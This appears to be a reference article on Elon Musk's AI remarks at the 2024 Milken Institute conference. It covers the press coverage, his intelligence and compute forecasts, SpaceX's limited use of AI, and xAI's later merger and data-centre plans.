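# Elon Musk's remarks on AI at the 2024 Milken Institute Global Conference

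## The conversation of 6 May 2024 and how the press reported it

On 6 May 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, spoke with the financier Michael Milken at the Milken Institute Global Conference in Beverly Hills, California, before an audience mostly from finance. They discussed Mars, birth rates, free speech, immigration and aliens, and spent a little under five minutes on artificial intelligence (AI). Musk made three claims about AI, all of which appear in *Musk: SpaceX, Starlink use "basically" no AI*, an Axios news report from the same week. He forecast that biological intelligence, the intelligence of living brains, will eventually make up less than 1% of all intelligence, and that the rest will be digital, in computers. He said that SpaceX, including its satellite internet service Starlink, uses almost no AI. He also argued that a safe AI must seek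 the truth, which means its makers must never teach it to lie.

Musk had a large stake in AI. ArcaMax's *Elon Musk, Argentina's president headline 27th Milken conference*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times preview, recounts that he co-founded OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, as a nonprofit, left it in 2018, and sued it in 2024, alleging that it had broken its founding charter in pursuit of profit. In 2023 he founded a competitor, xAI, whose chatbot is called Grok. Foley's *Elon Musk clearly sees AI hallucinations* cites a Bloomberg report that xAI was close to raising $6 billion the week of the conference. When Musk told a room of investors that AI was no help yet with rockets, or that nobody should teach an AI to lie, he was therefore talking about his own products as well as his competitors'. His biography on the Milken Institute's *Elon Musk* page, where speakers supply their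 own, mentions none of this. It calls him "Co-Founder and Technoking" of Tesla and owner of X Holdings, the parent of the social network X, but omits SpaceX and xAI.

Milken became famous on Wall Street as the "junk bond king" because he dealt in the high-interest debt of risky companies. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk's doomerist hobby is falling to sleep at night*, described him as a white-collar criminal turned philanthropist, whom Donald Trump pardoned. He chairs the Milken Institute, based in Santa Monica, which "bills itself as a nonprofit, nonpartisan think tank" (KFI AM 640, *Musk, Beckham, Milei Set to Participate in Milken Global Conference*, 2024). The institute's *Event Recap Report* (2025) counts more than 5,000 people, 1,030 speakers and 271 sessions at its annual conference in 2024, and lists Musk's conversation among the five that drew the most viewers online.

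### How the conversation ran

Musk's slot closed the first day of public sessions. Kalkine Media's *5 things I want to hear from Tesla CEO Elon Musk* (2024), a reprint of a column by Brian Sozzi of Yahoo Finance, gave the starting time as 5 p.m. In *Elon Musk talks Mars, AI and threats to civilization*, also a Yahoo Finance report, Khorram wrote that people began to queue two hours earlier, in a line as long as the hotel. Some of them left halfway through.

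Milken began by telling the audience that the session had originally been titled "How To Save The Human Race, and Other Light Topics", according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk talks space, AI and more in Milken Institute interview*. The institute's page for the event calls it "A Conversation with Elon Musk". Milken then played a clip of Musk speaking at the 2013 conference. In it, Musk named the three things he had expected, as a student, to matter most for the future of humanity: the internet, sustainable energy, and life on more than one planet.

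Most of the conversation continued in the same way, with Milken presenting something Musk had once said and Musk expanding on it. *The World at Inflection* (Altenbach, 2024), a long write-up of the conference for the investor-relations firm RedChip, covers the prompts in order, from free speech, socialism and regulation to video games as a model for schools, dying on Mars and reusable rockets.

AI, by contrast, seems to have come up through questions from the audience. One was about what AI would do to the future of humanity, and another, which Milken read out, was about whether AI could speed up Musk's efforts in space. Musk took no impromptu questions and left the stage quickly at the end. None of the accounts mentions Milken following up on any of the three AI claims, or anyone asking Musk what he was measuring when he gave a percentage of intelligence or which AI systems he had been quizzing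 about rocket engines.

Neither Musk nor Milken brought up Tesla, which much of the press had come to hear about. The company was laying off staff in large numbers and had just cut its entire Supercharger department. One question on Sozzi's wish list was about AI: "If you see yourself as an AI company, why bother making low-margin cars?" Hetzner complained that Milken "just let Elon talk about Elon". Tesla's cars, as Axios pointed out, use AI extensively for driver assistance, so an audience that heard only about SpaceX got a lopsided idea of how much Musk's companies relied on the technology.

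### The recording and the written record

The institute streamed the talk and put the video online, which is the authoritative record of what Musk said. No official transcript appears to be public, although the Milken Institute (2026) has issued one for a later session with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. The published quotations therefore come from reporters and, apparently, from automatic captions. Altenbach quotes Musk as objecting to a teacher "doing a board will act", which must be "a vaudeville act", since Musk had just compared schools to vaudeville. Altenbach and Euronews, whose article Nordot redistributed, also have him hoping for a "space-bearing" civilisation, while Teslarati and Hetzner have "spacefaring".

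The reports of the main AI remarks are more reliable, because several outlets give them in nearly the same words. Axios and Euronews both include "eventually" in the 1% forecast. Axios and GMX (2024) both quote "basically no AI" for SpaceX, and Axios, Khorram and Teslarati give the same sentence about lying, except for one pronoun. Only Euronews quotes Musk calling AI perhaps "the most important question of all" and describing biological intelligence as a "backstop". These quotations are probably right too, but they deserve a little less weight because they appear in only one account.

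Reports differ even on how long Musk spoke. Khorram wrote that he spoke for 30 minutes, but Tesla Mag's *Future perspectives during his interview at the Milken Institute* lists chapter times for the video, and the last chapter starts at 38 minutes and 9 seconds. The AI chapter lasts four minutes and 45 seconds (28:36 to 33:21), at most an eighth of the talk, and falls between chapters on the survival of civilisations and on birth rates. Altenbach's account, the fullest in writing, goes directly from rockets to population growth and omits the AI discussion.

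None of these accounts reports Musk giving a date in this conversation for any AI milestone, or discussing electricity or compute (the chips and processing capacity that train and run AI systems). Euronews remarked on the missing date, writing that Musk "did not appear to envisage how long this will take". He may still have touched on these subjects, because roughly two thirds of the exchange went unquoted. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, the AI chapter has room for some 700 words, including questions, and the AI quotations in all these accounts together come to about 240. Some of the rest may have been jokes, Milken reading questions, or a forecast that no reporter chose to include.

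### What each outlet took from it

Axios put SpaceX's lack of AI in its headline. Since the launch of ChatGPT, companies of every size had been hurrying to show that they could use generative AI, so it was news that the owner of an AI company said his rocket business had no use for it. GMX built its report on the same remark. Foley, a columnist for Reuters Breakingviews, took it as a warning about hype. Foley also cited Ken Griffin, the founder of the investment firm Citadel, who said at the same conference that when he asks chief executives how they use AI, they tend to smile and talk about unrelated projects.

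The attention was out of proportion to the time Musk spent on AI. *Shaping a Shared Future*, from Worth magazine, a media partner of the conference, called the SpaceX remark the biggest takeaway on AI, "at least when it came to generating headlines", and added that other sessions had covered AI more extensively and with more substance. In one of them, California's attorney general, an under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security and the musician will.i.am discussed whether the states or Washington should set AI rules.

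Other reports gave AI little attention. Hetzner's Fortune article led with the podcasts about fallen civilisations that Musk plays to get to sleep. *Elon Musk isn't the only CEO thinking about falling birth rates* (Brady and Gordon, 2024), a Fortune newsletter, highlighted demography. On Space.com, *'I don't see any evidence of aliens'* (Tingley, 2024) reported Musk's remark that some 6,000 Starlink satellites had never had to steer around a UFO. Khorram focused on the silence about Tesla.

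Only two of these outlets led with the 1% forecast, the boldest of the three claims: Euronews and the South Korean business paper The Asia Business Daily, in *Musk: "99% of Human Intelligence Will Become Digital"*. Perhaps an undated forecast about shares of all intelligence is harder to turn into business news than a company that does without AI today.

Most accounts left out part of what Musk said about AI. Axios and The Asia Business Daily reported all three claims. Khorram and Teslarati reported the remarks on SpaceX and on truth but not the forecast, Euronews reported only the forecast, and GMX reported only the remark on SpaceX. The two Fortune pieces and Tingley's reported none of them. A year later, Benzinga's *Jensen Huang, Magic Johnson, Patrick Dempsey, Linda Yaccarino and more bigwigs* (2025) mentioned birth rates, democracy and merit in its summary of the session.

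### Where the reports went wrong

The press reported Musk's forecast less accurately than his other remarks. Euronews opened its article by saying that AI "will soon surpass human intelligence", but three paragraphs later it quoted him as saying "eventually", and it noted that he had given no timescale. "Soon" turns an open-ended claim into one that readers could check within a few years and hold against him.

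The Asia Business Daily gave the right timeframe but wrote in its headline that 99% of *human* intelligence would become digital, which sounds as if people's minds will move into machines. The body of the article gives the claim as other outlets reported it, that biological intelligence will shrink to under 1% of the total because digital intelligence grows. The error may have come from the translation into English or from shortening the headline. Foley wrote instead that only 1% of "knowledge" would be biological, "presumably meaning stored in human brains". That is a much weaker claim, since libraries and hard disks already hold far more than anyone remembers. Axios quoted Musk carefully but later described his claim as a theory that digital intelligence "will replace biological brains". Biological intelligence could become a smaller share of the total without being replaced, and the "backstop"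 remark in Euronews suggests that Musk expected the brains to stay.

The press distorted Musk's remarks about SpaceX less. Khorram's paraphrase changed "basically no AI" to no AI. Foley wrote that Musk had given generative AI "a whirl at SpaceX and Starlink" and found it inadequate, which goes further than the quotations. Musk said that he asks AI systems about rocket engines and electrochemistry and gets terrible answers, and, separately, that his companies have not seen a use for AI. He may have had company trials in mind, but no account quotes him describing one.

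The outlets also disagreed on the day. Axios gives Monday night, and the caption by the Getty photographer Gomes (2024), in *Milken Institute's Global Conference Held In Beverly Hills*, gives 6 May, which was a Monday. Tingley's text gives Tuesday 7 May, directly under a photograph dated 6 May. Euronews gives Thursday, which is impossible because the Milken Institute's *Livestream* (2024) page shows public sessions only from Monday to Wednesday. The Euronews article dates from Friday 10 May, judging by the link to it in The Day After AI's *Elon Musk Envisions a Future Dominated by AI*, so somebody may have assumed that the talk took place the day before. The Michael Dukakis Institute then reprinted the passage without correcting the day.

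Teslarati wrongly placed the conference in Santa Monica, probably because the institute has its offices there. Other reports differ between "Los Angeles" and "Beverly Hills" because the Milken Institute (2024) announced the venue as "The Beverly Hilton in Los Angeles", although the hotel is in Beverly Hills, a separate city almost surrounded by Los Angeles. These discrepancies don't affect what Musk meant, but they show how little some of the articles were checked.

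### Remarks from other occasions

A harder problem for anyone citing the talk is that reports mixed it with other remarks Musk made about AI that spring. In the clearest case, GMX followed the SpaceX remarks with his guess, without saying when he made it, that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025. It then reported his view that AI had been held back first by a shortage of Nvidia chips, then by a shortage of voltage transformers (the equipment that steps grid power down to the voltage a data centre needs), and would soon be held back by a shortage of electricity.

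GMX attributed these lines to a live-streamed interview on X, but put them at the end of an article about the Milken conference, so a hurried reader is likely to assume Musk said them there. The interview was about four weeks old by then; Morris (2024) wrote about it on 9 April in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*. GMX also introduced the guess as a prediction that AI "will outsmart us all", but the quotation compares AI with any *one* person. An AI smarter than any one person could still fall well short of all people working together, so the paraphrase is a much stronger forecast than the quotation.

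Musk's 2024 talk should also be distinguished from his closed-door conversation with Milken at the following year's conference, on Sunday 4 May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Musk at Milken Says AI Can Offset Losing Some Government Workers* (2025) reported, citing one unnamed attendee, that Musk called the US government inefficient and said AI should take over functions that some public workers were performing. He was then about to wind down his role leading the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's project to shrink the federal workforce. The accounts of the 2024 talk include no similar remarks. That talk is also much better documented, with a video and a dozen or so written reports, while the 2025 remarks are known only from the attendee's paraphrase.

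## The forecast that biological intelligence will fall below 1%

Musk based the forecast on a trend he thought was already under way. "The percentage of intelligence that is biological grows smaller with each passing month," he said, according to Nordot's copy of the Euronews report, and "eventually" it would be less than 1%. He said biological intelligence could still serve "as a backstop, as a buffer of intelligence", by which he may have meant that people would take over if the computers broke down. Axios reported that he didn't know what people would do the rest of the time.

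Musk had made a similar prediction in 2018, when he told Axios, for its HBO television series, that digital intelligence would exceed biological intelligence "by a substantial margin", and called this obvious. He returned to the 1% figure in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, the president of the payments company Stripe. According to Patel's transcript, he said that human intelligence will at some point be less than 1% of the total if AI keeps growing, and that it would then be "difficult to imagine" people being in charge of AI. Five months later, in *Elon Musk on AI*, an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, he compared people's future position to that of chimpanzees today.

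A group's share of all intelligence doesn't determine whether it is in charge. Chimpanzees would not run the world even if they outnumbered people a hundred to one, because control in that case depends on how much more intelligent one mind is than another. A huge number of mediocre AI systems could likewise hold 99% of all intelligence without any of them being able to outwit a clever person.

### No date and no unit

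No observation could disprove the forecast as Musk stated it on the Milken stage, because "eventually" sets no deadline. His remark that the biological share of intelligence shrinks with each passing month is easier to check but not very informative. On almost any measure, the share falls whenever digital intelligence grows faster than human intelligence, and companies install computers much faster than the population grows.

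The lack of a unit for measuring intelligence is a bigger problem. If there were one, and H and D were the totals of human and digital intelligence, the biological share (leaving out animals) would be H/(H + D), which reaches 1% when D = 99H. If H and D start out equal and H stays constant, D has to double about 6.6 times to get there. That takes 3.3 years if D doubles every six months, and one year if D grows tenfold every six months, a rate Musk gave for AI hardware that spring. So the fall from 50% to 1% could be quick once digital intelligence has caught up, but the formula can't be used to work out when that will happen or whether it already has.

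Musk came closest to naming a unit in the Patel interview, where he wondered how many "petawatts of intelligence" would be silicon and how many biological. He was measuring intelligence by the power it consumes, and a petawatt is a million gigawatts. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so eight billion people use about 160 gigawatts. Patel put the world's AI hardware at 20 to 25 gigawatts. The biological share in early 2026 was therefore still close to 90%, and reducing it to 1% would take some 16,000 gigawatts of AI, more than thirty times the average electricity use of the United States. This calculation assumes that a watt produces the same amount of thinking in a chip as in a brain, and there is no reason to believe that.

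Compute has similar faults as a measure. Better software can raise digital intelligence without any more compute. A thousand copies of one language model use a thousand times the compute of one, but they share the same blind spots. Extra compute also seems to bring diminishing returns. A machine-made WordSpike summary of what appears to be Musk's September 2025 interview on the All-In podcast attributes to him the rule that ten times the compute roughly doubles intelligence. The summary is weak evidence of what he said, but under that rule the 6.6 doublings would need about four million times as much compute, compared with 99 times as much if intelligence rose in proportion to compute.

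### The dated forecasts of spring 2024

Musk did give dates at other events that spring. On 8 April 2024, Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, interviewed him on X, and GMX appended that interview to its conference report. HeraldLIVE (2024) quotes Musk as saying that artificial general intelligence (AGI), if it means AI "smarter than the smartest human", would come "probably next year, within two years". He also guessed more narrowly that it would come around the end of 2025. Morris noted that he had previously expected full AGI in 2029.

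In the same interview, Musk made a second forecast, about all people together. Morris paraphrased it as AI being smarter than every human on earth within five years, which could mean smarter than each person separately. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) gives the full wording. Musk said that "the total amount of sort of sentient compute of AI" would probably exceed all humans in five years, or about 2029, so he was comparing all AI systems combined with all people combined. In the notation above, he was forecasting when D would overtake H, a date the Milken remark left out.

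Some weeks before the Tangen interview, Musk took questions by video link at Bosch's Connected World conference. New Atlas reported him saying that the AI compute coming online appeared to be growing tenfold every six months. He admitted that this couldn't last, since it would soon "exceed the mass of the universe". He told Tangen that the growth was at least tenfold every year, and perhaps every six to nine months.

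He inferred a sequence of shortages from that growth. A data centre needs chips, equipment to feed them and power to run them, so the scarcest of the three sets the limit. When that shortage eases, the next scarcest becomes the limit.

In 2023 companies could not buy enough chips, and Musk told Tangen that the shortage was still holding up his own company, which needed about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train Grok 2 and would need 100,000 for Grok 3. He expected voltage transformers to run short as chip makers caught up. Transformers reduce the 100 to 300 kilovolts that utilities deliver to the few volts that chips run on, which Musk called "a lot of stepping down". Electric cars also compete for them. Once companies had both the chips and the transformers, he expected the grid to have too little electricity left to run them, and he thought this would happen in 2025. By April he was less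 definite, telling Tangen that electricity would become crucial in the next year or two, according to BTW Media.

### How fast compute grew

Compute has grown quickly since then, but far more slowly than tenfold every six months, which would be a hundredfold a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated in early 2025 that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. In 2024, it estimated that the compute used to train the largest individual models had grown four- to fivefold a year.

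Figures from Musk's own interviews also rule out tenfold growth every six months. At that rate, AI compute would have grown 10,000-fold in the two years between the Bosch conference and the Patel interview. Given Patel's 20 to 25 gigawatts, all the AI hardware in the world would have drawn about 11 megawatts in early 2024, even on the generous assumption that newer chips did five times as much per watt. The 20,000 chips for Grok 2 alone draw about 14 megawatts. Musk may have been describing a brief surge or the orders of a few companies.

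By September 2026 he was using a far lower number. IANS's *Musk warns G20 of looming AI power crunch* (2026) reports that he told a G20 session on emerging technologies in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, that production of AI chips was rising by 40 to 50% a year. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since chips also do more work with each generation, but a rise of 50% a year and a hundredfold rise are too far apart to both describe the same boom.

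If digital intelligence grew in step with Epoch AI's rate of 2.3-fold a year, biological intelligence would take five and a half years to fall from an equal share to 1%, instead of one year. If each tenfold rise in compute only doubled digital intelligence, the fall would take about 18 years.

### Whether the electricity ran out

Musk correctly predicted the kind of problem data centres would face. The International Energy Agency, in *Energy and AI* (2025), found that waiting times for voltage transformers and cables had doubled in three years, and estimated that grid constraints could delay about a fifth of planned data centres. Fortune reported in January 2026 that two large data centres in Santa Clara, California, might sit empty for years for lack of power.

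xAI hit the same problem. Musk told Patel that to get a gigawatt running for its data centres in Memphis, the company had to gang together many gas turbines, and that after trouble with permits in Tennessee it built the power plant across the state line in Mississippi. Other companies can't easily copy this, he said, because turbine makers have sold their output through 2030. Only three companies in the world cast the blades and vanes that go inside.

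He also said outsiders underestimate the demand for power because they multiply the number of chips by the power each one draws. That leaves out networking, storage, and cooling on the hottest day of the year, which adds 40% in Memphis. Operators need another 20 to 25% in reserve for when generators are being serviced. He estimated that 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips need about a gigawatt of generating capacity, or three kilowatts each.

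But Musk's own remarks show that the general shortage he had predicted for 2025 didn't arrive that year, because he was still predicting it in 2026. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, he said the industry would be making more chips than it could turn on "very soon", and "maybe even later this year". In February he told Patel that chips would start piling up towards the end of the year. In September he told the G20 that there would be a significant shortfall in 2027, of at least 15 gigawatts according to analysts he didn't name. That would be well over half of all the AI hardware Patel counted in February.

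The date may have slipped partly because growth rates alone can't determine it. Musk told the G20 that available power outside China was rising by only 10 to 20% a year, and that "the faster rising thing will eventually overwhelm the slower rising thing". That is true, but the timing depends on how much spare power there is at the start. The International Energy Agency estimated that all data centres, including those not used for AI, consumed about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. A user that small can grow quickly for years before the world as a whole runs short, even if some grids are already full. Musk's figures also changed. In February he had called electrical output outside China "more or less flat", which is hard to reconcile with growth of 10 to 20% unless he meant only the power available to data centres.

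The shortages have also come in a less tidy order than in the Bosch version. By February 2026, Musk's biggest worry about chips was memory, and he expected chips in general to become the limit again if data centres moved into orbit, where he thinks power will be plentiful.

### Smarter than any one person

Musk's later remarks also imply that his end-of-2025 prediction for AI smarter than any human was wrong. At Davos, he said such AI might come by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027, according to NDTV.

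He changed his mind in November 2026. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that within ten days that month, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and proofs separating major classes in algebraic complexity theory. On 22 November Musk wrote in a reply on X that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", as quoted in srmanuel's Free Republic forum post *Welcome to the Singularity* (2026). The Israeli news site Walla linked his announcement to the Riemann proof in *הסופר-אינטליגנציה כבר כאן* ("Superintelligence is already here").

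Musk later said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would meet his definition of superintelligence because it goes beyond what people have managed (EconoTimes' *Musk Sets Riemann Hypothesis Proof as AI Superintelligence Test* (2026)). He chose this test after the proof was out, so it is weaker than one chosen in April 2024. It is still a serious test, because generations of the best mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis. In this field at least, AI has therefore contributed something that no single person could.

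It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to the AI. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the proof with the company's model Claude and published it. According to VentureBeat, human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. But some of the conjectures solved in November were solved by a 16-year-old who ran an AI pipeline from her laptop. If a high-school student can get such results, most of the mathematical skill is probably in the software.

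But "smarter than the smartest human" suggests more than mathematical ability. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars on these forecasts and got no answer, thinks AI falls well short elsewhere. In early September 2026 he wrote that machines still make things up, and that AI had solved approximately none of the ten challenges he had set at the end of 2024. The November proofs have since contradicted any general claim that AI can't match exceptional people, but they don't resolve his complaint about reliability, because most everyday answers can't be checked step by step by a computer, as the Riemann proof could be.

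The accuracy of Musk's forecast depends on the definition used. If AI only has to beat every individual at some of the hardest intellectual work, Musk was about a year late on his end-of-2025 guess. If it has to be at least as good as a capable person at everything, the forecast has failed so far.

### How the dates have moved

Marcus also complains that Musk keeps making the same prediction with a later date. The table lists the forecasts by occasion and converts phrases such as "five years" into calendar years.

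| Occasion | AI smarter than any one person | AI beyond all people together | Too little electricity for the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch, early 2024 | – | – | 2025 |
| Tangen, April 2024 | end of 2025, or within two years | about 2029 | a concern within a year or two |
| All-In, September 2025 (from WordSpike) | 2026 | 2030 | – |
| Davos, January 2026 | end of 2026, at latest 2027 | 2030 or 2031 | perhaps late 2026 |
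| Patel, February 2026 | – | 2031 or 2032 | late 2026 |
| The Economist, July 2026 | – | about 2031 | – |
| G20, September 2026 | 2027, for writing software | – | 2027 |

Marcus has a point about the first column, but its claims differ. On 31 August 2026 Musk posted that by the end of 2027 AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level, meaning anything that doesn't require "shaping atoms". That excludes physical work but covers every task on a computer, which is more than he promised Tangen. At the G20 the next day he said that in 2027 people would no longer be able to compete with AI at writing software, just as they can't compete with the chess program Stockfish. Three weeks later, *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026) reported that he had predicted AI would surpass people in all fields by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest.

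The forecast about all people together has moved more regularly. It was five years off in April 2024, five years off at Davos and "roughly five years" off in July 2026. Within a month at the start of 2026, Musk changed it from "by 2030", about which he was "confident" (Fortune (2026)), to "2030 or 2031" at Davos and then to "five or six years" in the Patel interview. These forecasts do not indicate that the event is getting closer, even though AI improved enormously over those two years. The five years he gave Tangen end in April 2029. Testing the forecast then would require a way to add up the intelligence of eight billion people, which Musk has not yet suggested.

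## The statement that SpaceX uses almost no AI

Musk's remark about SpaceX described the present, so it is easier to check than a forecast. According to GMX, he told Milken that space exploration was, oddly, "one of the areas where there's almost no AI used", then said that SpaceX used "basically no AI" and Starlink none. He added that he wasn't against using it.

Musk overstated his claim about the field as a whole. NASA's Curiosity rover, for instance, had been choosing some of its own laser targets on Mars since 2016, using software that NASA describes as artificial intelligence. His claim about his own companies is more accurate, but how accurate depends on what he meant by AI.

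### Musk's three test questions

Musk seems to have meant language models, the systems behind chatbots, because his evidence was a set of questions he asks each new model. The questions cover the Fermi paradox, rocket engine design and electrochemistry, and he said the answers so far had been terrible.

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why nobody has found a trace of another civilisation, when our galaxy seems old enough for one to have spread all over it. It has no accepted solution. *'I don't see any evidence of aliens'* reports that Musk gave his own on the same stage. He argued that a civilisation that lasted a million years could have settled the whole Milky Way, so civilisations are probably rare and precarious. A model that repeats the standard explanations might bore him even if it makes no mistakes.

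Rocket engine design has right and wrong answers, and Musk is well placed to recognise them. But companies keep much of the best knowledge private, and US export controls restrict a lot of it, so a model trained on public text lacks it. A question about electrochemistry, the study of reactions that produce or consume electricity, such as those in batteries, is fairer because textbooks cover much of the subject.

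An expert who asks every new model the same questions will notice when the answers improve, and is less likely to be fooled by fluent nonsense. But Musk didn't publish the questions or answers, or name the models, so nobody else can repeat the test.

Musk's assessment was plausible at the time. xAI reported that Grok-1.5, its newest model when he spoke, correctly answered about 36% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, where guessing would get 25%. The benchmark consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology that experts wrote to be hard to answer even with a search engine.

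Terrible answers about engines don't show that SpaceX had no use for AI. Designing a rocket engine is among the hardest things the company does, and a model that fails at it might still draft test software, search old failure reports or help a Starlink customer whose dish has stopped working.

### Rockets that land themselves

SpaceX's machines already made many decisions without people. Between June and November 2023, Starlink satellites made 24,410 manoeuvres to avoid collisions, or about 133 a day. In 2025 they made more than 1,000 a day, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share offering that June.

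Software can avoid collisions using orbital mechanics and statistics, without machine learning. It can predict the paths of a satellite and a nearby object, calculate the probability of a collision given the uncertainty in both paths, and plan a short thruster burn if that probability is above a set limit. In the prospectus, SpaceX describes its system as "automated" and "autonomous" but doesn't call it AI, even though it was presenting itself to investors as an AI company. That suggests machine learning plays little part in the system.

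The boosters of the Falcon 9, SpaceX's main rocket, have been landing themselves since December 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Lars Blackmore, who led the landing work at SpaceX, described the method in 2016 in *The Bridge*, the magazine of the US National Academy of Engineering. As the booster falls, its computer has a fraction of a second to find a path to the landing pad within the limits of its fuel and engine. SpaceX solves this by convex optimisation. In a convex problem, any solution that can't be improved by small changes is the best one overall, so the computer can't get stuck on a path that is only better than similar ones. Engineers write the equations in advance, and the method doesn't depend on learning from examples.

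If AI means language models, or even machine learning in general, Musk's statement was probably close to the truth in May 2024. The word "basically" allows for exceptions that outsiders couldn't see, such as engineers using chatbots on their own initiative. But researchers used the term AI long before chatbots existed, and many applied it to any software that plans and acts without a person in control. By that definition, SpaceX was one of the heaviest users of AI in the world.

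### xAI at the time of the talk

xAI's stated mission was to understand the true nature of the universe, so a question about the Fermi paradox was close to what Musk had founded the company to answer. It had announced Grok-1.5 in March 2024 and was working on Grok 2. On 26 May, less than three weeks after the conference, it announced that it had raised $6 billion. Fortune (2024) expected some of its work to serve commercial ends, "such as helping to power new features for X, and perhaps Tesla". SpaceX wasn't on that list.

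None of these facts came up on stage. Axios mentioned xAI as background, and GMX called Musk "the Tesla and xAI boss". No account quotes Musk mentioning xAI or Grok, so it is unclear whether he was including his own chatbot when he said "terrible".

### How SpaceX became an AI company

SpaceX acquired Musk's AI company, xAI, on 2 February 2026, less than two years after he made the statement. The deal included X, which xAI had absorbed in March 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described xAI as having billions of dollars in debt and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other companies.

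In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX put $7.7 billion of capital spending into AI, about three quarters of the total, and about $1 billion into its rocket business. It told investors that its potential markets were worth $28.5 trillion a year, of which AI made up $26.5 trillion and space $370 billion, or 1.3%. Keith Snyder, an equities analyst, estimated that xAI accounted for 71% of SpaceX's valuation, and told Fortune (2026) he hoped most investors had not given weight to the company's AI projections.

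Much of SpaceX's AI income comes from renting out computers. In May 2026 Anthropic, one of xAI's competitors, agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use about 325,000 Nvidia chips. That is $3.75 billion a quarter once the full rate applies. In a later quarter of 2026, according to Thairath Online, SpaceX's AI business brought in $2.56 billion, while rockets and satellites brought in about $5.25 billion. Hong (2026) reports in *'It will inherit your thoughts'* that Musk told staff in August that AI could overtake the company's other businesses as soon as September. Anthropic's rent would supply most of the revenue needed for that, even if SpaceX's rocket engineers never used Grok.

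There is less evidence that SpaceX uses AI in its own work. Tech Jacks Solutions, a minor source, says Grok already has a role in Starlink customer support. If so, Musk could no longer say that Starlink doesn't use AI. xAI is also working with Tesla on Macrohard, a project to build software agents that can do people's work on computers. The project aims to design rocket engines, according to *xAI's new Macrohard project aims to design rocket engines using AI* (Çıtak, 2026). Rocket engines are one of the three subjects on which Musk had found AI terrible.

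In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* reported that some at SpaceX had been slow to adopt Grok for technical work because competing tools were better, and that some of xAI's own staff were coding with Claude.

The gamble in that headline was on Cursor, a tool for writing software with AI. SpaceX obtained an option to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares, and would have owed $10 billion in fees if it had walked away. It wanted both a better product and data for training Grok. Cursor records what programmers ask for, what the AI writes and how they correct it, and this record is useful for training because a computer can check much of the result. SpaceX later bought Cursor and had renamed it Grok Build by early December, as DevOps.com reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build* (2026).

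Musk also wants the rocket business to improve Grok. On 21 July 2026 he announced that Grok would be trained on SpaceX's "massive corpus of world-class engineering data", according to the vendor Basenor's blog. Tech Brew reports that in August he told employees they would "effectively be the parents of the AI" and encouraged them to use it to help "make it better". But the training data will exclude anything covered by US arms export rules. Those rules cover rocket engines, so Grok may still lack what it needs to pass that part of Musk's test.

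### Data centres in orbit

SpaceX's most ambitious AI plan is to put the computers in space. Musk argued for it in his February 2026 conversation with Patel and Collison. He expects a lack of electricity to limit AI on Earth. In orbit, he said, a solar panel produces about five times as much power as on the ground and needs no batteries because it is always sunny. He predicted that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within 36 months (by February 2029), and perhaps within 30 (by August 2028). SpaceX expects to start launching AI satellites "as early as 2028".

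Patel objected that energy makes up only 10 to 15% of the cost of owning a data centre, and that most of the money goes on chips, which nobody can repair in orbit. Musk replied that the problem was getting the power at all, and that chips are quite reliable once a trial run on the ground has exposed the faulty ones.

That may be a good reason to go to space, but it isn't enough to make space the cheapest option. By Patel's figures, even free electricity would cut costs by at most 15%, and SpaceX doesn't expect moving to orbit to make processors much cheaper by itself. Orbit is cheaper only if building and launching a satellite costs less than the power and buildings it replaces, or if electricity on the ground becomes far more expensive.

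The number of launches is a bigger obstacle. SpaceX assumes that each metric ton of satellite will carry 100 kilowatts of computing. At that rate, launching 100 gigawatts a year would require a million tons of satellites, or 10,000 flights of Starship, its new rocket, carrying 100 tons each. SpaceX made 165 orbital launches in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). By March 2026 it had put about 7,400 tons into orbit in total. As of June 2026, Starship had not begun delivering payloads to orbit.

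Musk nonetheless told Collison that he expected "a few hundred gigawatts per year" within five years. SpaceX was more careful in its prospectus, where misleading investors can lead to lawsuits. It said that 10 gigawatts a year (1,000 flights, by the same arithmetic) would already make an attractive business, and that the timeline for reaching 100 gigawatts a year "may be difficult or impossible to determine".

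The plan doesn't contradict what Musk said in 2024, because a rocket doesn't need AI in order to carry AI chips.

### How good the models have become

His complaint about the quality of the answers became outdated faster. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it reported a score of about 88% on GPQA Diamond, up from 36% for Grok-1.5. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk called Grok 4 "the smartest AI in the world". Chemistry is one of the three subjects GPQA Diamond covers, so "terrible" no longer describes how models do on hard chemistry exam questions.

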